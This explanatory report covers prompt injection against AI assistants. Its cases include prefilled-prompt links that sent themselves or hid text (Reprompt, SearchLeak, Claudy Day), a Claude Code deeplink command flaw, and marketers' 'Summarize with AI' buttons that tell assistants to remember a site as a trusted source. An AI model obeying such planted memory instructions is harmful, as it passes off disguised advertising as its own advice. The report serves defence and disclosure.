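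In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic replaces most permission requests with a classifier that checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, far more than the developers did.

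### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. OpenAI's 2026 guide for companies advises them to choose controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or manipulated. The CaMeL paper also describes prompt injection as "not fully solved", partly because CaMeL requires work from users.

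The strongest opposing claim comes from Anthropic, which commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that Anthropic should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

This is good evidence that auto mode stops most attacks of the kinds tested. If the attempts were independent, 720 failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger than that because there were only 72 scenarios. A more persistent attacker may also do better. In Anthropic's own tests, the automated attacker Shade eventually breached half of the coding scenarios with Fable 5, even with Anthropic's detectors switched on. Those tests used different safeguards, so they don't contradict the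 auto mode result, but they are a reason not to treat it as proof of security.

The two sides also apply different standards. Anthropic compares auto mode with an average person approving commands, and its figures suggest that auto mode is safer. Willison accepts that comparison but argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1% that works. Anthropic's standard may be enough for choosing how to supervise a coding agent, but Willison's is more appropriate for an agent that can empty a bank account.

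Willison would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, and doubts that auto mode could catch a software package whose normal-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package. In response, Willison has put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

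## Links that prefill a prompt: how they work and how they have failed

A link or button can open an assistant with text already in the input box, which the user can read, edit, send or delete. Somebody else may have written the text, but in the intended design it reaches the model only if the user sends it. The user therefore has to judge an instruction before the model receives it, rather than an action, as when an agent requests permission to act.

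Several products have not followed that design. Between April 2025 and August 2026, security researchers reported five that sent the prompt as soon as the user clicked the link, one that left part of the prompt out of the input box, and one in which the link could run a command before the user had sent anything. The vendors have since fixed all these flaws.

### How a link carries a prompt

A web address can end with a question mark followed by parameters, each with a name and a value. Search engines have long used them, so the address of a results page usually contains the words the user searched for. AI assistants adopted the same convention, and Microsoft (2026) lists such address formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The parameter is usually called q, for "query", and its value is the prompt, with spaces and punctuation converted into codes. When the page opens, the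 assistant's software decodes the value and puts it in the input box.

Links that open installed programs start with a program-specific prefix instead of a web address. Claude Code, for example, registers a prefix with the operating system, much as an email program does for links that begin with "mailto:". According to Anthropic, when someone clicks such a link, the operating system starts Claude Code, which opens a window in the folder that the link names, with the prompt in the input box. The user reads the prompt and presses Enter to send it. A link on a stranger's page can therefore open a session on the computer of the person who clicks it.

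A link can set more than the prompt. In GitHub's Copilot app, a link can set the code project, the branch and how independently the agent works. *Query Parameters*, a guide to LibreChat, a chat program that organisations can set up for their staff, lists parameters for the model, web search and custom instructions. Custom instructions are a setting, separate from the message, so a user who checks only the message box would probably miss them.

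### What people use these links for

Many of these links only save typing. Hunner (2024) set up browser shortcuts that start a chat with ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity from the address bar, but found no way to do the same with Gemini. *Claude Website* (Moore, 2026) describes an add-on that opens a new Claude chat containing the text the user has selected. In both cases the user chose the words, so there is little to review.

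Other links let one person write and test a prompt in advance for someone else to use. Anthropic suggests putting these links in the instructions that engineers follow during an outage, where a link could open the affected service's code with a diagnostic prompt. A monitoring alert could link to a prompt for investigating a particular measurement, and a project's introductory page could give newcomers a starting prompt. GitHub suggests adding launch buttons to internal documentation and ticket systems.

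Websites also use prefilled-prompt links for share buttons. *Share to AI*, an add-on for the publishing software WordPress, puts buttons on blog posts that open the post in a choice of assistants, with a prompt that the site's owner wrote. The owner and the reader are strangers, and the owner may want something that the reader does not.

### The review rules that vendors publish

Anthropic promises that a Claude Code link never executes anything on its own. The warning "Prompt from an external link" stays below the input box until the user sends or clears the prompt. If the prompt is longer than 1,000 characters, the warning also includes its length and a reminder to scroll through all of it, because a long prompt can push instructions off the screen.

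Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* describes similar rules for the company's desktop app. The app fills in the prompt for the user to review and send, and cuts it off at about 14,000 characters. That is still more than 2,000 words, which few people would read before pressing Enter. If the link names a folder, the app asks the user to confirm it, even if the user has trusted that folder before.

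The coding program Cursor has the firmest wording. Its *Deeplinks* states that the user must review and confirm the prompt, and that "Deeplinks never trigger automatic execution." The same applies to links that add a saved command or a standing rule. GitHub's app asks for confirmation before it creates a session from a link or installs a linked plugin, and it opens scheduled automations as drafts. GitHub does not say whether the confirmation for a new session shows the whole prompt.

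A LibreChat link can request *auto-submit*, which makes the program send the prompt as soon as the chat is ready. If an administrator switches this off, the prompt stays in the input box until the user sends it.

Some users want links that submit the prompt automatically. A post on Google's developer forum, *Let users share and auto-submit AI Studio prompts with a simple URL*, requests this feature for AI Studio and notes that Lovable, a service for building apps, already has it. On OpenAI's forum, *No ?q= Endpoint, No Excuse, This is why ChatGPT Is Falling Behind* complains that ChatGPT makes people press send after typing a question in the browser's address bar. The writer asks about 50 questions a day, finds Google much quicker, and insists that the extra step has nothing to do with security.

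In a reply in *New Deep Link to Trigger Agent Requests*, Cursor warned that someone could easily write a link that makes an agent download a program and use it to steal passwords, and that it is hard to confirm what a link will do before it runs. At the time, Cursor allowed links that trigger agent requests only if it had generated them itself.

### The click, the display and the send

A prefilled prompt reaches the model in three steps: the user follows the link and the assistant opens (the *click*), the prompt appears in the input box (the *display*), and the user submits it to the model (the *send*).

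Someone who clicks the link has agreed only to open an assistant. Microsoft advises people to hover over a link and check the address before clicking, but a long URL-encoded prompt is hard to read there. The domain does not help much either, since it usually belongs to the real assistant. The user first gets a fair chance to judge the prompt when the assistant displays it, and can then decide whether to send it. A product that does anything important before the user sends the prompt has therefore acted without the user's decision.

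### Prompts that sent themselves

The earliest case in this group involved ChatGPT's website. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), by the security company Tenable, reports that the site put a link's prompt in the message box and submitted it without the user's confirmation. Tenable told OpenAI on 15 April 2025. OpenAI had released a fix to everyone by the end of the month, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem remained. On 11 July, OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic submission.

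The protections use a label that browsers attach to each request, showing whether it came from the same site, from another site or directly from the user. A website could use this label to run a question typed in the address bar but not a prompt from another site. ChatGPT appears to be stricter, since the complaint on OpenAI's forum is about typed questions.

Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, had the same weakness. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, found that Copilot ran a link's prompt as soon as the user opened the link. One click was enough to expose personal data, and closing the chat did not stop the leak. Microsoft had patched the flaw by late January 2026. Varonis advised users to read any prefilled prompt before running it, which is sensible in general but could not have helped here, because Copilot ran the prompt before users had a chance to read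 it.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second route. The ordinary parameter on its own only filled Copilot's box, but adding an undocumented parameter made the prompt run. Varonis reported this in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. Once Microsoft had fixed Reprompt, a user or outside reviewer who tested only a normal link would have wrongly concluded that Copilot always waited for the user to send the prompt.

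Reprompt did not affect Microsoft's Copilot for businesses, but a later flaw did. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that EchoLeak had affected. The link was supposed to carry search terms, but Copilot also treated them as instructions and ran them after one click. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), Microsoft patched the flaw on its own servers in early June, before Varonis published its findings on 15 June.

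People expect a search link to run its query as soon as they open it. On an ordinary search engine this does little harm, because the query can only produce a list of results. SearchLeak shows that when an AI assistant adopts the same convention, the language model can also follow the query as instructions for what to do with the results.

Atlassian's assistant Rovo also ran prompts from links. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that Rovo gave no warning, requested no confirmation and did not label the session as started by a link. Customers could not avoid the risk by removing Rovo, because Atlassian does not let them uninstall it completely. Atlassian had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published the details in August 2026.

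Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* found that Claude's website left a prompt from a link for the user to send, while Claude Desktop sent the same prompt automatically. The prompt then appeared in the conversation, but the app collapsed long messages so that only the opening lines were visible. Another researcher had independently reported the flaw to Anthropic, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find.

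Luz (2026) explains in *PromptFiction* that an attacker's options depended on what the assistant could access. On a standard installation, that included the user's earlier conversations. On a computer set up for coding, clicking the link could lead to the attacker's code running. Anthropic restored the review step in version 1.1.2321, so a prompt from a link now runs only after the user sends it.

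### Text that the box did not show

Requiring the user to press Enter before a prefilled prompt is sent does not fully protect them if the input box hides part of the prompt. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes this flaw in Claude's website. Text inside certain HTML tags did not appear in the input box, but Claude processed it once the user sent the prompt. A user could therefore read every visible word and still unknowingly send an attacker's instructions. Oasis published the finding in March 2026, after Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw.

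Hidden text on a web page also relies on the model receiving text that the person can't see. But users are supposed to approve each sentence in an input box, which nobody expects of someone reading a web page, so hiding text in the box defeats their review. A warning that the prompt came from outside would have helped only if it had made the user abandon the prompt, since closer reading would not have revealed the missing text.

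The text in a box can also differ from the text in the link by accident. *Cursor looses the data after "&" in deeplinks*, a user's bug report, describes a prompt that Cursor cut off at an ampersand. The confirmation window showed only the first part. This was a nuisance but not a security problem, because the user saw the same text that Cursor used. For safety, the box has to match what the model receives, which matters much more than whether it matches the link.

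### A command that ran before the send

VPNCentral's *Claude Code RCE flaw let malicious deeplinks run commands on developer machines* (2026) reports that clicking a link could inject settings into Claude Code and make it run a command. The researcher Joernchen disclosed the flaw on 12 May 2026. According to Aikido (2026), it affected every version up to 2.1.117, and Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.118.

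Claude Code did not separate its start-up options from the prompt text that came with them, so it could treat part of the prompt as a setting. This flaw resembles SQL injection, and programmers can fix it just as reliably. The damage could occur when the session opened, without the language model following any instruction, so neither a better-trained model nor a more attentive user would have prevented the attack.

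### Which links run and which wait

Published accounts disagree about whether links submit their prompts automatically or wait for the user. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that links prefill prompts and also that their instructions "execute automatically", without distinguishing between the five assistants it listed. Expert Insights' *Multiple Security Loopholes Could Trick ChatGPT Into Sharing Private Data, Researchers Say*, which covers a later Tenable report, says ChatGPT submits the prompt automatically. But *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query* (eeriemyxi, 2026), a note to a browser script dated 31 January, says ChatGPT fills in the box but deliberately does not submit the prompt.

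Most of these accounts are compatible once the products and dates are separated, as in the table.

| Product | Date or version | After the click | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | April 2025 | Sent the prompt | Tenable |
| ChatGPT website | January 2026 | Waited for the user | eeriemyxi |
| Copilot Personal | Before the January 2026 patch | Sent the prompt | Varonis |
| Copilot Personal | Between the January and August 2026 patches | Waited, unless the link had an undocumented parameter | Varonis |
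| Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Before the June 2026 patch | Ran the search terms as instructions | Varonis |
| Rovo | Before the fix disclosed in August 2026 | Sent the prompt | Varonis |
| Claude website | March 2026 | Waited, but did not show all the text | Luz |
| Claude Desktop | Before version 1.1.2321 | Sent the prompt | Oasis Security |
| Claude Desktop | Version 1.1.2321 onwards | Waits for the user | Luz |
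| Claude Code | Current documentation | Waits, with a warning | Anthropic |
| Cursor | Current documentation | Waits for the user | Cursor |
| GitHub Copilot app | Current documentation | Requests confirmation before creating a session | GitHub |
| LibreChat | Current documentation | Waits, unless the link requests auto-submit and the administrator allows it | LibreChat |

By February 2026, ordinary links to ChatGPT and Claude's website prefilled a prompt but left the user to send it, so Microsoft's general statement was too broad. Microsoft did add that the effectiveness of such links varied by platform and had changed over time. The Decoder reproduced a Microsoft screenshot of an assistant answering a prefilled prompt, but a still image cannot show whether somebody pressed send first.

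The evidence for ChatGPT's current behaviour is weaker than for the other fixes because it rests on a script writer's note and a forum complaint, though both are consistent with what OpenAI told Tenable. The account in Expert Insights probably describes tests that Tenable ran before the protections were in place. The table omits Perplexity and Grok because the available accounts do not make clear whether their links only fill the box or also send the prompt.

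The lower rows list vendors' promises, which are weaker evidence than tests. Anthropic promises that Claude Code links execute nothing on their own, yet versions up to 2.1.117 could run a command from a link. Users can also undo a vendor's protection. For example, installing a script that automatically submits ChatGPT prompts removes the review step, and unless the script checks where a link came from, it may also submit prompts from strangers' links.

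### When reading the prompt protects the user

Suppose a user reads everything in the input box and sends only prompts that they would have been willing to write. This care protects them from a hostile prompt only if the software meets four conditions:

1. The user can see the whole text. Nobody can object to an instruction that is folded away or off the screen. Claude Desktop folded long prompts after sending them, and Claude Code's warning about length addresses the same problem before the send.
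2. The model receives exactly what the user sees, with nothing added by the link. Claude's website broke this condition in Claudy Day. A link that sets custom instructions outside the message box could break it too.
3. The text appears before the send. In Claude Desktop, the prompt became visible in the conversation only after the app had submitted it, when reading could reveal the attack but no longer prevent it.
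4. Nothing happens until the user deliberately sends the prompt. ChatGPT, Copilot Personal, Microsoft 365 Copilot search, Rovo and Claude Desktop all broke this condition by running prompts themselves. Claude Code broke it in another way, by letting a link run a command as the session opened.

The word "deliberately" matters in the fourth condition because clicks can be faked. Anthropic's browser extension once accepted clicks that another extension had faked, and if a send button had that weakness, a click on it would not show that the user had agreed to anything.

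A product has to meet all of the conditions, because each covers a gap that the others leave open. In March 2026, Claude's website met the fourth condition by waiting for the user to send the prompt, but the user saw only part of the text they were approving. Fixing auto-submit therefore does not necessarily fix the display. A product that displayed every character and then sent the prompt after one second would meet the first two conditions but give the user no time to decide.

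Even when all four hold, they cover only what the link itself supplies. Tenable points out that a link's prompt can ask for a summary of a web page that contains an injection. The prompt in the box is complete and accurate and looks harmless, and the assistant encounters the injection only when it fetches the page. A Claude Code link can likewise select a project folder whose standing instructions the agent will load, although Claude Code still applies its usual permission rules and checks whether the user trusts the folder. The user depends on the same defences against these attacks as against any other indirect injection.

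The conditions also assume that the user reads the prompt. People who open many prefilled prompts may stop checking them, as developers did with permission requests. Others may read the text without seeing why it matters, for instance when a request for a summary ends with an instruction to remember the website as a trusted source.

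## Consent, disclosure and trust in prefilled prompts

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were putting prompts of this kind behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Over 60 days, its security researchers found about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all meant to make an AI assistant remember the company, often as a trusted source. Marketers and security researchers disagree about whether people who clicked for a summary also consented to the instruction to remember the company.

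### What Microsoft counted

The researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and read the prompts inside them. A typical prompt asked the assistant to summarise an article and then to remember the website as an authority on its subject. The most aggressive prompts contained whole advertisements for the assistant to store, including lists of product features. The companies behind the prompts were legitimate businesses from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and food, and one of them sold security products.

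The study shows that ordinary companies do this, but not how common it is. Microsoft did not publish the total number of AI links it examined. It counted distinct prompts, each of which could have appeared in one email or in thousands. It would also have missed buttons on web pages that nobody linked to by email. Every prompt in the count targeted the assistant's memory because the researchers were looking for such prompts.

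Microsoft also counted attempts, whether or not they had lasting effects. A company benefits only if the prompt reaches the model, the assistant stores the instruction, and the stored note changes a later answer. Microsoft illustrated the storage step with a fictional website, which afterwards appeared in an assistant's list of memories. In its example of harm, also fictional, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog and, weeks later, commits millions to the supplier that the assistant recommends. Microsoft also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce reported behaviour.

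Getting an assistant to store something may be easier than changing its answers. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models that write their own notes about a user. The user made a passing remark in an unrelated chat, such as one about a dinner menu. One model's notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% of cases, and the other four models' did in at least 99%. Without the remark, the rate was no more than 5%. The researchers then asked a new question and checked whether the answer left out information that mattered for a decision. The omission rate rose clearly for only one model, DeepSeek, by 8 percentage points compared with the same chat without the remark.

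These rates don't carry over to summary buttons, because a remark about anxiety is very different from an order to trust a company. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) is more relevant. It examines how social media posts that an agent reads during routine tasks can corrupt its memory and influence its recommendations and summaries. The researchers used a private copy of a social network, so no real users were exposed. Neither paper measures how often clicking a summary button changes what someone later buys.

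### Cases on company websites

*AI Recommendation Poisoning*, by the website security company Reflectiz, describes a vendor of consent management software, which websites use to get visitors' permission to collect data. The vendor's blog had "Summarize this blog post with" buttons for four assistants. The prompt behind them contained a request for a summary, but the vendor also tried to change readers' assistants without their permission by including an instruction to tag the article "as a source of expertise for future reference".

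The second case involved a web security software vendor with pages comparing its product to competitors' products. Next to the AI buttons, the vendor told readers not to just take its word for it. But the prompt limited the assistant to the vendor's own page, so readers who wanted a second opinion got the vendor's opinion again. The prompt also instructed the assistant to save the vendor's domain as a trusted source on security.

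Reflectiz judged a third company, a payment processor, less harshly. The processor's prefilled question was about how it makes instant international payments possible. The question presupposes that the company does this, but contains no instruction about memory. Reflectiz calls it aggressive marketing and adds that most links of this kind are harmless.

Reflectiz sells a service that detects such buttons. It does not say how many websites it examined, and the biased answers in its article are illustrations, not test results. Reflectiz also writes that the prompts run immediately, without confirmation, but some assistants wait for the user to press send.

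### The tools behind the buttons

Companies can add these buttons without writing code. Yesilyurt (2025) proposed a method called CiteMET ("Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable") in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, a post for publishers that were losing visitors from Google. The post included example links for five AI services, each with a request to summarise an article and a phrase presenting Yesilyurt's own site as an authority. Four of the five phrases were meant to affect future answers. The suggested button text, such as "Summarize this article in ChatGPT", mentioned only the summary.

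Many of Yesilyurt's other examples contain no memory instruction. A button on a shop's site could open a comparison of its product with alternatives, one on a recipe site could adapt a dish to a restricted diet, and one on a course page could produce a study guide. These examples are useful to readers and show that the format works without a request to be remembered.

Yesilyurt offered a free link generator and a WordPress plugin. Three days later, Yesilyurt (2025) reported in *CiteMET Method Part 2* that hundreds of people had responded and that teams had begun testing the method. Microsoft traced the trend it saw to public tools, including a ready-made code package called CiteMET. As evidence that the method worked, Yesilyurt shared screenshots of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Those visits may have come from people following links in the summaries they had just requested,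 so the screenshots don't show that stored memories had any effect.

Another WordPress plugin includes a memory instruction in its default prompt. According to WPZOOM's guide, *Social Icons Widget PRO*, the plugin's buttons for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity are off until the site's owner switches them on. The default prompt tells the assistant to summarise the page and remember the site as a trusted source. Owners can edit the prompt, and none of the guide's six alternatives, such as a translation or a list of discussion questions, mentions memory. But an owner who switches on the buttons and keeps the default prompt will distribute a memory instruction they didn't write and may not have read. Some of the companies in Microsoft's count may have done the same with a similar tool.

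### The marketers' case

Websites have long had share buttons that put text, such as a headline and a link, into a draft social media post. Few people would call these deceptive, because the visitor can read and change the draft. WPZOOM's buttons similarly put a prompt into the assistant's input box. If the assistant waits for the visitor to send it, a visitor who wants only the summary can delete the rest of the prompt.

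Marketers can also argue that they are open about what they do. Yesilyurt published the method and told readers where to find ChatGPT's list of memories. Some regular readers may want their assistant to favour a site they trust. Yesilyurt compares the method to building an email list, a normal way for a business to stay in touch with interested people. In *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, de Wet (2026) writes that CiteMET's creator responded to Microsoft's report by saying that "remember" was never intended to be coercive.

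The comparison with an email list leaves out that subscribers see the sender's name on every message, so they know who is trying to persuade them. When a stored note affects a recommendation, the recommendation seems to come from the assistant. One of Yesilyurt's own examples takes advantage of this. A shop would promote its AI buttons before Black Friday so that its brand was already stored in customers' assistants when they started asking what to buy.

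The comparison with social networks has a similar weakness, because a draft post is a message to other people, while a memory instruction changes how the visitor's own assistant works. Opinion is divided even within the industry. *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026), from the search marketing news site Search Engine Roundtable, calls the people behind such buttons "spammers".

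### Where security researchers draw the line

Microsoft and Reflectiz object most to lasting changes in an assistant's memory that the user doesn't know about or consent to. A stored note can affect answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click. A leading question is less of a concern because it affects one answer, which the user sees just after leaving the company's page and can discount. Microsoft compares the practice of storing such notes to adware, which stays on a device and keeps promoting products without the owner's informed consent. The practice is most worrying for health and financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm.

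This line is fairly easy to apply, because anyone who reads the prompt can see whether it contains an instruction to store something. Microsoft suggests that security teams search their organisation's email and chat for AI links with words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". Someone has to review the results, since a student's prompt asking for a summary that cites its sources would match too.

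Disclosure is harder to define. Microsoft calls the instructions hidden, but also says that the prompt appears in the assistant's input field. An instruction can therefore be hidden until the user clicks the button, then visible in the input field. Marketers can say that the user saw the instruction before sending it, while security researchers can say that the user chose to click without knowing about it.

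Assistants can also store things without being told to, as the models in *Remembered as Brief* did. According to Glasp, a web highlighting service, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that ChatGPT would mainly rely on a background process that builds its memory from past conversations. A leading question about a company might then add something to memory even if the prompt didn't ask ChatGPT to remember anything. We don't know how much this affects later answers, but it makes a prompt's wording a less reliable guide to whether its effect will last.

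### Steering that leaves memory alone

A stricter view is that a neutral label misleads if the prompt behind it steers the answer in a way the label doesn't mention, whether or not it affects memory. Reflectiz's case of the web security vendor supports this view. If the vendor had removed the instruction to save its domain, the button would have been ordinary marketing by Reflectiz's standard. But readers who accepted an offer of a second opinion would still have received a summary based only on the vendor's page.

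The stricter view has some support from research on *dark patterns*, which are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine people's autonomy or well-being. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, lists 37 patterns from earlier research that could apply to chatbots. It groups them into five areas, from misuse of data to pressure to spend money. The report gives examples of many of the patterns but doesn't measure how common they are.

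The taxonomy is about the design of chatbots, not buttons on other companies' websites, but some of its patterns fit by analogy:

- *Disguised ads* are promotions that people don't recognise as such. Joshi and colleagues point out that users can rarely tell whether a chatbot's product suggestion is based on their own data, search results or a commercial arrangement. A planted memory adds another possible cause that they can't see.
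- *Bad defaults* are preset options that benefit a company because most people leave them alone. WPZOOM's default prompt is an unusual case, because the site's owner accepts the default but the visitor's assistant receives the instruction.
- *Bait and switch* means attracting people with one offer and giving them something worse. The web security vendor's offer of a second opinion fits this quite well. A summary button with a memory instruction fits less well, because the reader does get the summary.

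Joshi and colleagues also stress that a dark pattern can work on people who are aware of it, and that designers may create one unintentionally. A company therefore can't rule out a dark pattern by showing that it meant no harm or that the text was visible.

One objection to the stricter view is that every prompt steers the answer somehow. A request for three bullet points leaves out most of an article, and no button has room to list every choice. A more practical version would require companies to disclose only steering that benefits them and would probably affect whether a reader clicks. They would not need to mention a limit of three bullet points. An instruction to use only the company's page would be fine behind a button labelled "Summarise this page", since readers expect that, but misleading behind one that offers a second opinion.

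### Four versions of one button

Suppose a mortgage broker puts an AI button on an article about fixed-rate loans. It could take four forms:

- **Plain summary.** The label is "Summarise with AI", and the prompt is a request to summarise the article.
- **Leading question.** The whole question is printed on the button: why are this broker's loans the safest choice for first-time buyers? The same words appear in the input box.
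- **Visible memory instruction.** The label is again "Summarise with AI". The input box shows a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the broker as a trusted source on mortgages.
- **Concealed memory instruction.** The label and the prompt are the same as in the previous version, but the user can't see the instruction before the model receives it, because the assistant sends the prompt itself or leaves part of it out of the box.

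| Version | Is the label accurate? | Visible before sending? | Can the user edit it? | Meant to last? | Whose interest does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mainly the reader's |
| Leading question | Yes | Yes, even before the click | Yes | No | Mainly the broker's |
| Visible memory instruction | Only in part | Yes, but only after the click | Yes | Yes | The reader's for the summary, the broker's for the memory |
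| Concealed memory instruction | Only in part | No | No | Yes | The reader's for the summary, the broker's for the memory |

The plain summary is the easiest to defend because a reader who asks for it has chosen the article as a source, even though the article may favour the broker's own loans.

The leading question is one-sided but honest, because readers know what they are sending and whose website it comes from. However, the model receives the question as if the reader had written it. Joshi and colleagues describe *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's opinions and assumptions. The answer may therefore favour the broker more than the reader realises. It may well be more biased than the summary from the third button, even though the leading question is more honest.

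Because the memory instruction is visible, readers can refuse it, but only if they notice the second half of the prompt and understand what it does. The broker could make the label accurate by changing it to "Summarise and remember us". Two separate buttons would be better, because readers could then get the summary without editing the prompt. Joshi and colleagues recommend that chatbot makers let users opt in to additional uses of their data, such as personalisation. Applied here, the same principle would let readers choose separately whether the chatbot remembers the broker.

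Users cannot consent to an instruction concealed in a prefilled prompt, even if the assistant ignores it, because they never had a chance to refuse it.

The third and fourth versions can have the same prompt. Whether the user sees the instruction depends on the assistant, which the broker doesn't control. A broker who tests the button carefully in one assistant may later find that another sends the prompt automatically, or that an update has introduced a display flaw. A website can reliably avoid giving hidden memory instructions only by leaving memory instructions out of its prompts.

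### Why visible is not the same as understood

The marketers' case depends on people reading and understanding the text in the input box. No known study tests this directly for prefilled prompts, so the evidence has to come from research on related questions.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people about system prompts. They found that 68% definitely wanted some transparency about the prompts and another 21% wanted it in certain situations. While 79% liked the idea of having some influence over the prompts, only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. More people preferred structured options, such as setting preferences or choosing from a list.

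When Neumann and colleagues asked participants what they wanted, the most popular choice in the settings menu was the full text of the prompt (47%), while at the start of a new chat it was a summary (39%). A prefilled prompt gives people the full text and unrestricted editing at the start of a chat, when many would have preferred something simpler. The comparison is imperfect, because official system prompts can run to hundreds of lines while a prefilled prompt may be a single sentence. People who say they want to see a prompt may still not read it.

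Researchers have better evidence on how carefully people check what they approve. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, most of the paid developers approved a clearly dangerous command. A reader who wants a quick summary of a blog post has less expertise and less reason to be suspicious, but may see only one prefilled prompt in a week, while the developers had many requests to approve.

Even careful readers may not realise what the instruction means. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that users often have an incomplete idea of what AI systems remember and how those memories affect answers. A user could easily think that telling an assistant to remember a site as a trusted source is like bookmarking it. To see why it matters, they would have to know three things the prompt doesn't explain: that the assistant keeps notes between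 chats, that it might use this note when they ask, for example, which mortgage to choose, and that its answer may not mention the note.

The text's position can also mislead users. People normally write the text in their input box themselves, so text that appears there after a click may look like part of the assistant's own feature. Claude Code addresses this by warning users that a prompt came from an external link. The warning shows that somebody else wrote the text, but not what the text will do.

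### Checking the memory afterwards

A user who misses the instruction can still look for its effects. Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and ask the assistant to explain suspicious recommendations. The advice is sensible, but people are unlikely to follow it unless they already suspect something. The assistant's explanation may also be unreliable, because it comes from the model that the saved instruction has influenced.

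A list of memories also gives users less control if the assistant keeps information elsewhere. In May 2025, Willison complained that ChatGPT's newer memory feature no longer let users browse its notes and delete unhelpful ones. If the background process that Glasp describes is now the main source of ChatGPT's memory, deleting an item from the saved list may not remove everything the assistant stored from the conversation that produced it.

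Showing people what an assistant remembers affects how much they trust it. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people thought less of a chatbot whose memory they couldn't see, and more of one that displayed its memory. This gives developers a commercial reason to show what they store. Displaying memories could also lead people to trust a list that is incomplete or contains an advertiser's instruction they haven't noticed.

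Xu and colleagues propose a different kind of control, which works before the assistant stores anything. They collected 179 cases in which people had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted the information into 15 categories. They built FENCE, a system that lets users choose categories to keep out of memory and applies their choice to later conversations. In a trial with 15 people, participants described it as more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards.

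The trial was small, and the researchers were testing their own system. FENCE was designed to protect private information, not to block advertising. But an assistant could apply a similar rule to prefilled prompts and store no instruction from a link unless the user separately confirmed it. The user would then get a short question about the memory alone, which is easier to judge than a clause at the end of a summary request. To apply the rule, the assistant would have to record which words came from the link, even after the user edited them.

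Researchers could test whether people understand these buttons by giving each participant one of the four versions at random, recording who edits the prompt, and then asking participants what it was for. A week later, they could ask each participant's assistant for a recommendation and check whether it favoured the company. This follow-up would provide evidence about lasting effects, which Microsoft's count does not.

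### What the law settles

Joshi and colleagues define dark patterns more broadly than the law does. Legal definitions focus on unfair and deceptive trade practices, including those that lead people to give up money or data. Design researchers also count psychological and cumulative harms, so a button can fit the taxonomy and still be legal.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The prohibition applies to websites as well as traditional advertising, and the Commission does not have to prove that anyone was deceived.

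The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions, which can include failing to make a commercial purpose clear. An action or omission counts as misleading only if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans deceptive and manipulative interface design, but only on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. A company's own blog would not usually count as an online platform.

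It is debatable how these rules apply to prefilled prompts, and neither Microsoft nor Reflectiz cites a court ruling or a regulator's decision about one. The strongest case would be against a concealed memory instruction, because the label mentions only a summary and the user has no chance to find out about the rest. The company could reply that the instruction probably had no effect on anyone's purchases, and there is little evidence either way. That reply might be stronger in the EU, where the legal test includes the likely effect on a consumer's decision.

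A company with a visible instruction could add that the whole prompt was on the screen before the user sent it. A regulator might answer that a label can still mislead if most people miss the text that corrects it. Evidence of how many people read and understand such prompts would therefore matter in court as well as in design. The leading question printed on the button would be much harder to challenge on these grounds, unless it made a false claim about the broker's loans.

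Consumer law may not cover everyone affected. The EU directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, and the finance chief in Microsoft's fictional example was choosing a supplier for a company. It is also unclear who is responsible when a website's owner publishes a default prompt that a plugin's maker wrote, and an assistant's developer allows text from a link to change the assistant's stored memory for a user.
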